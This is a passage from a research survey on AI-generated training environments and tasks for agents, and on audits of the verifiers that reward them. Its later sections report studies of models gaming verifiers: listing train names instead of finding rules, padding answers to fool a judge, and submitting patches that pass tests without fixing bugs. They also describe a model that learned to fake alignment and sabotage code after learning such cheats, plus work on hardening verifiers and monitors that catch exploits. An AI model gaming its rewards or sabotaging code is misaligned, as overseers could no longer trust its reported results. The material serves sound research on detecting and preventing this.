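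The two sets of results are inconsistent in another way. Zhu and colleagues state that all their held-out tests use the same 30 environments, yet the 36.4% they report for 60 training environments is far above any 4B score in the table. If the scores are comparable, stopping at 60 environments worked better than their selection method. More likely, the two experiments used different difficulty settings or scoring. The decline from 60 to 160 environments and the advantage of selection are each more reliable than any comparison between the two experiments.

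### Environments built for a diagnosed weakness

A generator could also write environments that train capabilities a model lacks. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from the model's rollouts on tasks it needs to improve at, such as customer service. A language model lists the capabilities these tasks require and labels each one as present, lacking or not needed in each rollout.

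Suppose 80 failed rollouts and 50 successful ones required the agent to find the right customer record, and it didn't find it in 40 of the failed rollouts and 5 of the successful ones. The error rates are 50% and 10%, a gap of 40 percentage points. TRACE keeps a capability if this gap is at least 20 points and the capability was lacking in at least 10% of all failed rollouts. The gap requirement excludes mistakes that are common but don't affect the outcome.

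For each remaining capability, a model writes an environment in which success depends mainly on that capability. The environment has the same tools and rules as the original work. TRACE then trains an adapter, a small separate set of weights, for each capability, and the model chooses which adapter to use for each new task.

TRACE raised a 30B model's success rate on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench from 32.9% to 47.0% with only two to four of these environments. Reinforcement learning directly on the original tasks reached 37.8% with the same number of rollouts. TRACE also raised the number of perfect scores on ToolSandBox, another tool-use test, from 19 to 26 out of 129.

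These gains per environment are hundreds of times larger than Agent-World's, but TRACE tailored its environments to one known kind of work, while Agent-World aimed for general improvement. Separate adapters also prevent training on one capability from interfering with another. Kang and colleagues found that merging the capabilities into one model could reduce performance, much as Zhu and colleagues found with mixed image puzzles.

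Agent-World includes a similar cycle of diagnosis and further training. After two rounds, its 14B model gained 5.2 points on τ²-bench and 3.4 on function calling. Dong and colleagues do not compare this with an equal amount of extra training on untargeted tasks, so it's unclear how much the diagnosis contributed.

EnvHarness reshapes existing environments and keeps their original verifiers, and it outperformed pipelines that generate new environments. Keeping a proven verifier avoids the errors a model might make in writing a new one, but the developer needs to already have environments with good verifiers.

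### How many environments are enough

Adding text environments generally helped, even when the existing ones could already generate unlimited problems, so the number of distinct environments still matters. But the curves don't establish how many a developer needs. Gains slowed after about 20 environments in EnvScaler and 500 in Agent-World, and the average gain per environment differed about thirtyfold between EnvFactory and Agent World Model.

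Near-duplicates are one reason the numbers vary. Two booking applications with different names may require the same sequence of searching, comparing and confirming, but still count as two environments. If a pipeline produces many such pairs, its curve will flatten early even though the model could still improve with new kinds of environment.

The experiments that varied the number of environments also used small models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model may already have the basic skills that the first few dozen environments teach, and would then gain less from them and need more unusual ones. It might also be able to learn different skills with less interference between them. None of these curves extends beyond 1,978 environments, so they provide no evidence on whether MiniMax's hundreds of thousands are excessive.

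Another problem is that the tests resemble the training tasks. RLVE's held-out puzzles came from the same collection as its training puzzles, and models trained in the simulated applications were mostly tested on tasks that also involve clear instructions and tool calls. A model could stop improving on such tests while still learning other kinds of work from new environments.

In studies that compared sets of the same size, the choice of environments sometimes mattered more than the number. Zhu and colleagues' 4B model had a single-turn score 3.1 points higher with 30 selected environments than with 30 random ones. With all 170 environments, its score was 0.3 points lower than with the 30 random ones.

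## WorkFactory and tasks generated from lists of occupations

One way to choose which environments to build is to work through an official list of jobs. The US government's Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) sorts all paid work into 23 major groups and hundreds of occupations, and the government's O*NET database describes the duties, skills and tools of each occupation. In 2026 several groups used these lists to generate training tasks. The largest of these projects, *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used language models to write 112,686 tasks for 612 occupations. Each task ends in a file such as a spreadsheet or a report.

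### Occupations, skills and finished work

WorkFactory draws its task ideas from three kinds of seed. The first is the occupations in the SOC, which a model divides into narrower roles. It then searches the web for background on each role and invents a situation in which someone would need a piece of work. The second is published agent skills, which the model links into chains, as SkillSynth did. For example, one skill might extract prices from suppliers' quotations, and another might use them to model yearly costs. The third is real work products from the web. For each one, the model infers what request could have led to it.

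The model then plans each task backwards from the finished work. It lists the facts the solver will need, decides which file or message will contain each one, and marks the results the solver must work out. In Zeng and colleagues' example, a company must choose one of four shipping-carton suppliers for a three-year programme. A PDF contains the suppliers' quotations and the expected demand of 48,000, 60,000 and 78,000 cartons a year. The request sets a discount rate of 8%, which the solver must use to convert each supplier's charges into today's money before recommending a supplier.

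In the first version, Supplier C's quotation didn't say whether freight was included. To find such gaps, an agent attempts the task with only the request and the files, and reports anything that prevents it from finishing. Another agent then edits the files, in this case by adding a freight charge of $0.15 per carton. The charge totals about $23,700 in today's money over three years, which could change the recommendation. A reviewer checks that the repair hasn't done the solver's work, and then an agent attempts the task again. Zeng and colleagues discard a task if it still can't be completed after three repairs.

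The whole process used 11.7 million tokens per task, which cost about $1.50 at the prices Zeng and colleagues list for the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. To measure the effect of the planning and repairs, they built 5,000 tasks in each of three ways and trained the same 35B Qwen model on each set.

| How the tasks were built | Files contradict each other | Result can't be derived | GDPval-AA rating after training |
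|---|---|---|---|
| Plan lists only the files | 32.8% | 24.9% | 1245 |
| Plan also lists the facts | 25.7% | 6.9% | 1293 |
| Plan lists the facts, then repairs | 4.8% | 3.3% | 1326 |

The untrained model's rating was 879, so even the most error-prone tasks produced about 80% of the improvement. The true defect rates could be higher, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash both built the tasks and reported the defects.

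### Training without a grader

WorkFactory's tasks have no tests or rubric. GLM-5.3, a stronger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, attempted each task, and a program removed rollouts that repeated themselves or produced too little. For the longest 5% of rollouts, Zeng and colleagues also required a judge to prefer GLM-5.3's work to DeepSeek's. They did not check whether the answers to the other tasks were right.

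They fine-tuned three Qwen models on these rollouts and tested them on four benchmarks of professional work. The best known is GDPval, a set of 220 tasks from 44 occupations that experienced professionals wrote for OpenAI. In the GDPval-AA version, a language model picks the better of two anonymous submissions, and the results produce ratings like those in chess.

| Model | GDPval-AA | JobBench | Workspace-Bench | OmegaUse-OfficeVal |
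|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 661 → 1375 | 4.7 → 39.9 | 26.9 → 51.3 | 1.7 → 11.8 |
| 35B | 879 → 1565 | 28.9 → 62.4 | 47.1 → 56.5 | 7.1 → 21.2 |
| 27B | 975 → 1612 | 37.8 → 63.1 | 49.4 → 59.2 | 10.2 → 26.6 |
| GLM-5.3 (teacher) | 1646 | 66.4 | 61.8 | 31.1 |

The ratings imply that a judge would prefer the 35B model's work to GLM-5.3's in about 38% of comparisons, up from about 1% before training. But none of the trained models outperformed the teacher on any of the four tests, and the choice of teacher made a big difference. When Zeng and colleagues trained the 35B model on 30,000 tasks, its rating was 1483 with GLM-5.3's rollouts and 1248 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. The 235-point gap is close to the 219-point gap between the two teachers' own ratings. The tasks seem to be useful mainly for collecting demonstrations from a stronger model.

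Some of what the 35B model learned may be persistence. It averaged 25 turns per GDPval task before training and 86 afterwards.

Adding more tasks from the same pipeline soon did little to improve the 35B model's rating. The first 5,000 tasks raised it by 447 points, while going from 75,000 to 110,000 raised it by 13, which is within the margin of error.

### A mechanical engineer's workbook

*WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated 20,000 tasks from 65 O*NET occupations and gave each task a detailed rubric. Every part of the system uses GLM-5.2, the predecessor of WorkFactory's teacher. The model has four tools to search the web, open web pages, run code and display images.

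One of the 65 occupations is mechanical engineer. The model reads a description of the occupation's duties and searches the web for documents that a mechanical engineer might use. One task includes three real booklets from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, and nine other files that were apparently generated, including a machine layout, measurements, a log of observations and cost estimates.

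The request is an email from a manufacturing manager. A machine that shapes metal strip has exposed rollers and an exposed chain, and the company is considering three guards. The engineer has to compare them in a workbook with exactly five sheets.

Guard B is hinged and stops the machine when someone opens it, so it must be far enough from the rollers that the machine stops before a hand can reach them. The slowest of five stop tests took 0.42 seconds, and the site's rules add 0.10 seconds. The formula in the files then gives a minimum distance of 63 × 0.52 + 2, or 34.76 inches, but only 14.5 inches are available. Guard B also costs more than the $10,000 budget. Guard C consists of a rail, signs and a procedure, so workers could still reach the moving parts. That leaves Guard A, a fixed barrier.

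The rubric has 42 items, including these:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends Guard A, but only conditionally | 4 |
| Calculates Guard B's minimum distance as about 34.76 inches | 4 |
| Gives total costs of about $8,878, $13,582 and $1,576 | 3 |
| Rejects Guard C because the hazards remain within reach | 2 |
| Freezes table headers and makes problems easy to see | 1 |
| Claims that the workbook proves OSHA compliance | −5 |

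Zhu and colleagues describe their tasks as grounded in real documents, but in this example the email presents the OSHA booklets as background, and the numbers that determine the answer all come from the other files.

### One model in every role

GLM-5.2 also audits the finished task. It attempts the work without seeing the rubric, scores its own attempt, and judges whether each lost point was due to the attempt, the rubric or the task. It then repairs the faulty rubric items and files and tries again. Zhu and colleagues accept a task only when the model attributes no remaining failure to the rubric or the task. The first versions had an average of 2.6 such defects among 42 rubric items.

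The audit catches requirements that the files can't support. But it examines only items on which the attempt lost points, so, as in DeepSeek's pipeline, it misses any mistake that the model makes in both the rubric and the attempt. The model could also mistake its own failure for a fault in the rubric and remove a fair requirement. Using a different model for the attempt would make shared mistakes less likely, though models trained on similar data may still make many of the same ones.

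Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 20,000 of GLM-5.2's rollouts, one per task, so they didn't test how well the rubrics would work in reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before | After | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, rating | 1053 | 1352 | 1510 |
| APEX-Agents, tasks passed | 13.4% | 25.2% | 29.7% |
| JobBench, main set | 15.0 | 25.2 | 33.8 |
| JobBench, easy set | 56.0 | 70.1 | 75.5 |

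Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks in APEX-Agents, so the gain there is good evidence that the training transfers to tasks that people designed. The student again scored below its teacher on every test. These scores aren't comparable with WorkFactory's, because the two projects evaluated models differently. The same untrained Qwen model scored 15.0 on JobBench in one project and 28.9 in the other.

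### Applications chosen by occupation

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, used occupations to choose software instead of individual tasks. Their agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The dataset has 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, of which 94 are imitations of web applications and 16 are desktop programs. To choose the web applications, Wang and colleagues matched major occupational groups to kinds of software:

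| Occupational group | Kinds of application |
|---|---|
| Management | Customer records, project management, communication, analytics |
| Legal | Document signing, case management, legal research |
| Healthcare practitioners | Health records, medical imaging, scheduling |
| Transportation and material moving | Booking, travel planning, online shopping |

Wang and colleagues then divided the development budget among kinds of application in proportion to their weight in the Anthropic Economic Index, leaving out those below about 1% of weighted use. They treat the index as a guide to how much time office workers spend in each kind of software. But the index tracks what people use Anthropic's models for, so it probably overrepresents work for which people already use AI.

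For each task, one agent writes two programs. The first sets up the application's starting state, and the second produces the state it should be in when the task is complete. A separate agent, which can't see those programs, writes the verifier from the task description. The verifier must give 0 to the starting state and 1 to the completed state, and it must not contain certain shortcuts, such as awarding points just because a file exists. Several language models then vote on whether the task is sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts it. These two filters removed about 12% of the tasks that had passed the earlier checks.

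Testing only the two end states doesn't check how the verifier scores anything in between. One published task is to write spreadsheet formulas that pad employee numbers to five digits. Its verifier gives 0.3 of the reward for mentioning the right cells, and the code would give this even if the agent only typed "A2" to "A6" as text.

The verifiers were still good enough for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a 35B Qwen model on successful rollouts from Claude, then trained it on about 10,900 of the tasks with an algorithm related to GRPO. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop work, the original model scored 54.5%, the fine-tuned version about 53%, and the final version 62.1%, so the gain came from reinforcement learning, not from imitating Claude. A 397B model improved from 62.2% to 72.6%.

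Some of the largest gains were in LibreOffice Calc and VS Code, desktop programs that Wang and colleagues added separately from the occupation-based web applications. WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites that were not in the training set, is a better measure of what the web applications contributed. The two models gained 3.7 and 2.0 points on WebArena.

Wang and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on 3,000 rollouts from 10 web applications with fine-tuning on 3,000 from 80. Using 80 applications helped modestly, and doubling the rollouts from those 80 to 6,000 helped much more. They conclude that extra rollouts can't replace a variety of applications, but they didn't test 6,000 rollouts from the 10 applications.

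### Versions from model developers

Model developers have built similar systems for their own training, including OfficeVerse for the Solar Open 2 model. IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a 320B open model from the same organisation that led WorkFactory. Its developers used the SOC to spread general tasks over many occupations. They built the tasks from public skills, online services and workspace files, and repaired them after trial attempts. IQuest-Q1 has a GDPval-AA rating of 1530 and scores 55.7 on JobBench, but it also trained on much other material, so these scores don't show what the occupation-based tasks contributed.

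### Counting occupations

O*NET's 2019 taxonomy lists 1,016 occupations and has detailed data on 923 of them, so the 65 occupations in WorkGenesis are about 7% of those with data. They cover a larger share of workers, because they include some of the most common jobs, such as registered nurse, customer service representative and general manager. But WorkGenesis has about 300 tasks for each occupation, so sociology professors get roughly as many as registered nurses, although the United States has more than three million nurses.

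The occupations also closely match those in the main test, GDPval. The 65 include all 44 in GDPval, and even repeat its unusual placement of private detectives under retail trade. They also include lawyers, management analysts and financial analysts, whose fields make up APEX-Agents. The results therefore give little evidence about occupations the generator left out, although this overlap isn't the same as training on the test. Training on half of the GDPval occupations and testing on the other half would show whether the skills carry over.

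WorkFactory's 612 occupations come from all 23 major occupational groups, but CUA-Gym's table covers only 13 and leaves out construction, food preparation and the armed forces. Even when a group is in the table, the work its members do may not be represented. For example, booking and travel sites are mostly for passengers, whereas a truck driver or warehouse worker is more likely to use a delivery log or a stock scanner.

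### Who decides what is typical

Much of O*NET's data comes from surveys of workers, including how often they perform each duty. A generator could use those frequencies to decide which tasks to write. WorkGenesis instead prompts its model to treat the listed duties as "a menu" and build whatever task the available documents best support. The mechanical engineering tasks it produces therefore depend partly on which files are public. Both tasks that Zhu and colleagues publish in full rely on material from US federal agencies, which publish far more of their work than most companies do.

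In WorkFactory, a language model decides whether an idea is a plausible workplace activity. This check should remove absurd requests, but it can still pass plausible ones that hardly anyone in the occupation ever receives.

Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report asking people in these occupations whether the tasks resemble their work. Zhu and colleagues take their model's good results as evidence that the tasks are realistic. The results show that the tasks are useful, but a model could learn to read files carefully and finish a spreadsheet from unrealistic tasks. A more direct check would be to mix generated tasks with requests that workers recently received and ask others in the same job to identify the generated ones.

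### A task for an occupation and the occupation's work

A generated task can belong to an occupation and still train very little of what people in that occupation do. A registered nurse examines patients, gives medicines and notices when someone is getting worse. WorkGenesis can give an agent a nurse's files to analyse, but it can't provide a patient. In the engineer's task, somebody else has already inspected the machine, measured the gaps and timed the stops, and the engineer never finds out whether the guard fits.

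A task with a detailed request can leave out the hardest part of a job, even when the job is done entirely on a computer. WorkGenesis's task for film editors is to cut a 220-second interview to between 24 and 28 seconds. The request specifies the central quotation, the opening title, the closing text and the subjects to leave out. The agent still has to make clean cuts and readable captions, but the client has already made most of the decisions about what story to tell.

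The agent also can't ask questions. WorkGenesis instructs it to choose the most reasonable interpretation and record its assumptions. A human editor or engineer would often call the client, and judging when to call is part of the know-how that documents tend to omit.

GDPval and JobBench have much the same form, with a request, some files and a finished product, so a high score on them doesn't show that an agent can do the rest of a job. Many employers would still pay for help with this part alone. To better measure how much of a job an agent can do, a developer could test it on each duty O*NET lists for the occupation and weight the results by how often workers perform that duty. Paperwork would then count toward an agent's nursing score only in proportion to how often nurses do it.

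## Audits of generated verifiers

Even a realistic task can teach a model the wrong thing if its verifier scores the model's work incorrectly. WorkFactory and WorkGenesis mostly avoid this problem by fine-tuning on a stronger model's rollouts, but reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to it. During 2026, several groups tested verifiers by running them on correct but unusual work and on incorrect work designed to pass. They found many faults in both generated and hand-built tasks.

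### Impossible tasks, rejected answers and false rewards

Consider again the shop's order file, which lists one order twice at different prices, so that the total could be €50 or €55. The reference solution reports €50. The task could be faulty in three ways:

| Fault | In the shop task | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| The task can't be done | The order file is missing | Spends compute on attempts that all fail |
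| The verifier rejects good work | The instruction doesn't say which version to keep, but only €50 passes | Discourages a reasonable answer of €55 |
| The verifier accepts bad work | The tests check only that the report contains a number | Rewards a solver that never opens the file |

A reference solution that passes the tests shows that at least one solution earns the reward. The tests could still reject every other correct solution or accept wrong ones. The task may also be impossible for the solver if the reference solution relies on information the solver can't find. To detect the first two faults, someone has to run the tests on different correct solutions and on wrong ones.

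Running the reference solution against the tests is also less informative when one model writes the task, the solution and the tests. Suppose one person writes the solution and another writes the tests, and each independently misreads the instructions on 10% of tasks, always in the same way. Both misread them on 1% of tasks, and the mistake goes unnoticed. On another 18%, only one does, so the solution fails the tests and the mistake is caught. If one model writes both from a single reading, the solution and tests share any misreading, so the mistake goes unnoticed on 10% of tasks.

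Having a model review a finished task helps only if the model can spot the mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, had two leading models judge wrong programs that had passed a set of tests. The models were poor at recognizing faults in their own programs, and even the best judge did much worse on these than on a weaker model's programs. Zhang could not determine whether it mattered that the models had written the programs themselves, so strong models' errors may simply be harder to spot.

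### How a 1% error rate becomes a third of the rewards

A verifier that rarely accepts bad work can still give out many false rewards if most of the work is bad. Let s be the share of attempts that honestly succeed and f the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepts. If it accepts all the good work, then

false share of rewards = f(1 − s) / (s + f(1 − s)).

Suppose 2% of attempts succeed and the verifier accepts 1% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier correctly rewards 200 successes and wrongly rewards 98 of the 9,800 failures, so 33% of the rewards are false. If 30% of attempts succeed, the same verifier gives 3,000 correct rewards and 70 false ones, so about 2% are false.

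| Honest success rate | False share if the verifier accepts 1% of failures | False share if it accepts 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 71% |
| 10% | 8% | 31% |
| 30% | 2% | 10% |

When a verifier rejects correct attempts, a larger share of its rewards is false. If the verifier in the first example also rejected half of the correct attempts, 49% of its rewards would go to incorrect ones.

Verifiers that accept wrong attempts are a problem for generators that aim for difficult tasks. DeepSeek, for example, kept synthetic tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. If a verifier independently accepted 1% of wrong attempts, an impossible task would pass that filter 63% of the time. GRPO also gives a false success more weight on a hard task. A false success has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only success among eight attempts, compared with +0.77 if four correct attempts also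 succeed.

Training makes rewarded attempts more common, including false successes, but false successes don't necessarily become a larger share of the rewarded attempts. If every update made honest and false successes more likely by the same factor, that share would stay at a third in the first example. The damage would still grow, because once nearly every attempt passed, about a third of all attempts would be false successes, up from 1%. Their share of rewarded attempts rises if they are easier to learn than honest successes, for instance because one trick works on hundreds of tasks that each need a different honest solution.

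### Generated websites that don't work

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, measured how often generated tasks are impossible. They had a language model write 500 websites, including shops, banks and government services, with 6,842 tasks. They counted a task as feasible if some limited sequence of actions could complete it, and only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. The rest had problems such as broken links, missing buttons or goals that no action could achieve.

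The repair system combines fixed checks, such as whether every page is reachable, with language models that look for contradictions and missing steps. It first repairs the faults that block others, then checks again. Fixed checks alone raised the share of feasible tasks to only 53.2%. Three rounds of repair raised it to 90.7%, and the full method reached 94.8% and took about 18 minutes per website. People completed 37% of the tasks on the original websites and 91% on the repaired ones, which is good evidence that the improvement is real.

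The repairs also affected training. A small agent trained on the repaired websites completed 58.7% of the tasks on held-out sites. Without the component that checks feasibility, 75.6% of tasks were feasible and the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%. These results concern infeasible tasks and don't measure how often the websites' verifiers accept bad work.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests that people wrote for real projects often reject correct solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, the set of real issues mentioned earlier. Two models from different companies looked for requirements that appear in the tests but not in the instruction. To confirm a fault, a model had to write an alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it. The paper reports such a fault in 1,091 tasks (48%), and both models confirmed 963 of these.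 Running the code proves that the tests reject the alternative fix, but models still judge whether that fix is valid.

The obvious repair, adding the missing requirement to the instruction, is hard to make without revealing the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block wrong fixes on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) rejected the correct fix. One of these imported code from the wrong place, and another required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

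Running the correct fix catches those errors, but the surviving tests may still not block any wrong fixes. A language model judged whether they did, and of the 42 approvals that Rajan could check, 16 were mistaken. In the version without the initial filter, the judge marked seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

### Tests that accept wrong work

Rajan also measured how many tasks accept a wrong fix. He gave an attacking model the bug report, the tests and part of the correct fix for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and asked it for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. He then ran each successful patch and the correct fix on the same extra inputs. For 22% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the correct fix. The newer Sonnet 5.5 did so for an average of 58%, so a verifier that withstands one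 model may still fail against a newer one.

Different behaviour isn't always wrong. The figures fall to 8% and 22% when they include only differences on inputs that the bug report describes. Auditors can also mistake correct work for an exploit. When the attacker didn't see the correct fix, 31% of its passing patches turned out to be that fix.

A task that can be exploited may rarely be exploited in practice. To estimate how often ordinary training data contains false rewards, Rajan examined the successful rollouts that Yang and colleagues had used to fine-tune their SWE-smith model. He ran 873 patches that differed from the original code, and a model judged 60 of them, or 6.9%, to be wrong fixes. The corresponding figure for R2E-Gym was 5.4%. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 2.3% of a sample of rewarded rollouts were judged wrong. All three figures rely on models' judgements, and a second review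 of the SWE-smith patches gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. Still, these rates are much lower than the share of tasks that a determined attacker can exploit.

### What models learn from a faulty verifier

Logic puzzles provide the clearest case of training making false rewards more common. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used automatically generated puzzles in which a model must find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The study's loose verifier checks only whether an answer gives every train the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

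The strict verifier renames the trains and applies the same answer again, so a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. In the run with the loose verifier, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, the model's reward was about 3.5 points higher, on a scale of 10, than the strict verifier would have given. In the run with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

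They also tested released models and found such lists only in models trained with verifiable rewards. But two of the three Olmo models trained this way produced none, and the training methods of OpenAI's models are assumed, so the controlled training runs are stronger evidence.

Human-written tasks can have the same problem. People wrote the 800 basic scenarios in Gaia2, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps. Its verifier compares an agent's changes with a reference sequence and uses a language model to judge free text. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in training that filled its final answers with increasingly complicated code-like text until the judge accepted wrong ones. Adding a check on answer style stopped this.

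The finished verifier was tested on 450 rollouts that people had labelled. Of the rollouts it accepted, 99% were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model judging alone. The reported figures imply that about a third of all the rollouts were correct and that the verifier accepted roughly 0.5% of the wrong ones. If only 2% of rollouts were correct, the same error rate would make about a fifth of the rewards false.

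Zhang, by contrast, found little benefit from using more tests. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. He kept everything else the same and fixed the main analysis in advance. Throughout the 400 training steps, about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set, with no upward trend. Models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out problems than those trained on the larger set, and the data ruled out a difference of more than about 0.75 points at 95% confidence.

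The untrained model already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching a new way to cheat. In one group of 55 wrong programs for the same task, no two were identical, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce, whereas listing the trains works on every puzzle. This difference may explain why the two studies disagree, but they also used different models and tasks. Zhang's result doesn't show that weak tests are safe for larger models or longer training.

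### Effects on wider behaviour

Learning to exploit verifiers can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about how to exploit tests, then trained it on coding environments used at Anthropic. The model learned to cheat on the tests. It also began to fake agreement with its training goals, cooperate with malicious requests and attempt to sabotage code, although it had not been trained to do any of this.

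After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in chat-like evaluations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating and making the safety training more varied both helped. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable also helped, even though the model still learned to exploit them. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour depends on whether the model treats exploiting the tests as a violation.

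The wrong programs in Zhang's study look like honest attempts, so rewarding them may not have the same effect as rewarding deliberate cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave their model knowledge of exploits beforehand, so their experiment shows what can happen but does not measure how often it happens in normal training.

Later evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to such experiments. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an August 2026 Anthropic publication for the finding that exploitable environments contribute disproportionately to misalignment. Repairing the reward afterwards may not undo all the effects. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which the rate of cheating fell to 3% under a correct reward, but the ability to cheat remained.

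### Using weaker models to harden verifiers

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could repair verifiers well enough to resist exploitation by stronger models. Their system first moves the verifier into a separate sandbox and copies over only the files it needs to score, so an agent can't alter the verifier directly. One agent then reads the verifier's code and looks for a way to earn the reward without doing the task. Another agent repairs the fault, and the two repeat this for up to 15 rounds.

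A repair must pass a review and still accept a stored set of known correct solutions. A new agent that hasn't seen those solutions must also be able to complete the task. One repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new correct one because it no longer copied a file the new solution needed. The system then corrected the repair.

GPT-5.6-Luna did the hardening for two collections of terminal tasks, and GPT-5.6-Terra did it for KernelBench, where agents write faster code for graphics processors. The table shows the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, succeeded before and after hardening. The last two columns show its results when it was told to cheat.

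| Tasks | Honest success | Cheating without the verifier's code | Cheating with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (102) | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| SETA (155) | 95.3% → 90.3% | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% |
| KernelBench (53) | 98.7% → 98.1% | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% |

The system greatly reduced cheating by agents that couldn't read the verifier's code, and its recorded model use cost only $1.45 to $4.42 per task. It was much less effective against an agent that could read the code, so developers should prevent agents from reading it.

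Without the checks on repairs, honest success on Terminal-Bench fell to 71.2%, because the hardened verifiers rejected more good work. Zeng and colleagues did not train a model on the hardened tasks, so it's unclear how much the repairs would improve training.

Rajan's later repairs also relied on execution. He accepted a new test only if the correct fix passed it and the wrong fix failed. This produced tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes he eventually identified in SWE-smith's data. Each test rejects a known wrong fix, but a different one might still pass.

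A developer can also have a model monitor the rollouts. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026) tested this on thousands of rollouts that exploited terminal tasks. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest rollouts, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 44% when it saw just the actions and their results.

### Predicting which loophole a model will find

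Auditing a verifier before training could show a developer which faults to repair first. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured the share of programs passing the original tests that failed a larger set. This share closely predicted which tasks would produce false rewards (a rank correlation of 0.80). On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2% on the others. But the audit requires a second, better set of tests, which a newly generated task usually lacks.

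A model can exploit a loophole only if it first finds it by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore defines exposure as how often the untrained model produces a given kind of empty or irrelevant answer, times how often the judge accepts that kind of answer, times the number of answers per training step.

Suppose each step has 256 answers. If one kind of bad answer makes up 0.5% of them and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, its exposure is 256 × 0.005 × 0.9, or about 1.2 false rewards per step. Another kind that makes up 2% and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. The model should learn to exploit the second kind first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

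Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. In the 12 runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it always started with the kind of answer that had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that starting point in only six of the 12. Overall accuracy was also a poor predictor of whether a judge would be exploited. On hard problems, the more accurate of two related judges was exploited in all three runs, and the other in one of three.

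Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about 17% of the time, and not on easy ones, which it solved about 76% of the time. This fits the arithmetic above and means that reliable verifiers matter more when a generator keeps tasks difficult.

Lyu and colleagues, however, had to add bad answers to the model's earlier training to get it to exploit its judge. Without those answers, no model did so within 300 steps. Their method also starts from a list of known kinds of bad answer, so it gives no warning of kinds that nobody has thought of.

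*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where the true reward could be computed exactly. A model had to cite the facts that explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. One verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision and did not penalize extra ones. The model trained on it learned to cite too many facts. Its reward from that verifier rose to 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87.

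Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted the kind of problem that followed. Verifiers that scored too high encouraged padding, while random errors mostly slowed learning. The size of the damage varied too much between experiments to predict.

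### Generated verifiers compared with hand-built ones

The closest thing to a direct comparison of generated and human-written tasks is an attack on 1,860 terminal tasks from five collections. SETA's tasks were generated automatically, while people wrote those in the original Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The two papers on this attack do not describe how the other two collections, Terminal-Bench Pro and OpenThoughts-TB-dev, were built. Three leading models tried to pass each task's tests without doing the work or seeing the verifier's code, and a language model reviewed the attempts. Bercovich and colleagues then attacked the suspect tasks again and confirmed that 331 were exploitable.

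| Collection | Origin | Tasks | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETA | Generated | 1,376 | 17.5% |
| Terminal-Bench | Hand-built | 233 | 15.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Hand-built | 89 | 15.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | Not stated | 200 | 24.0% |
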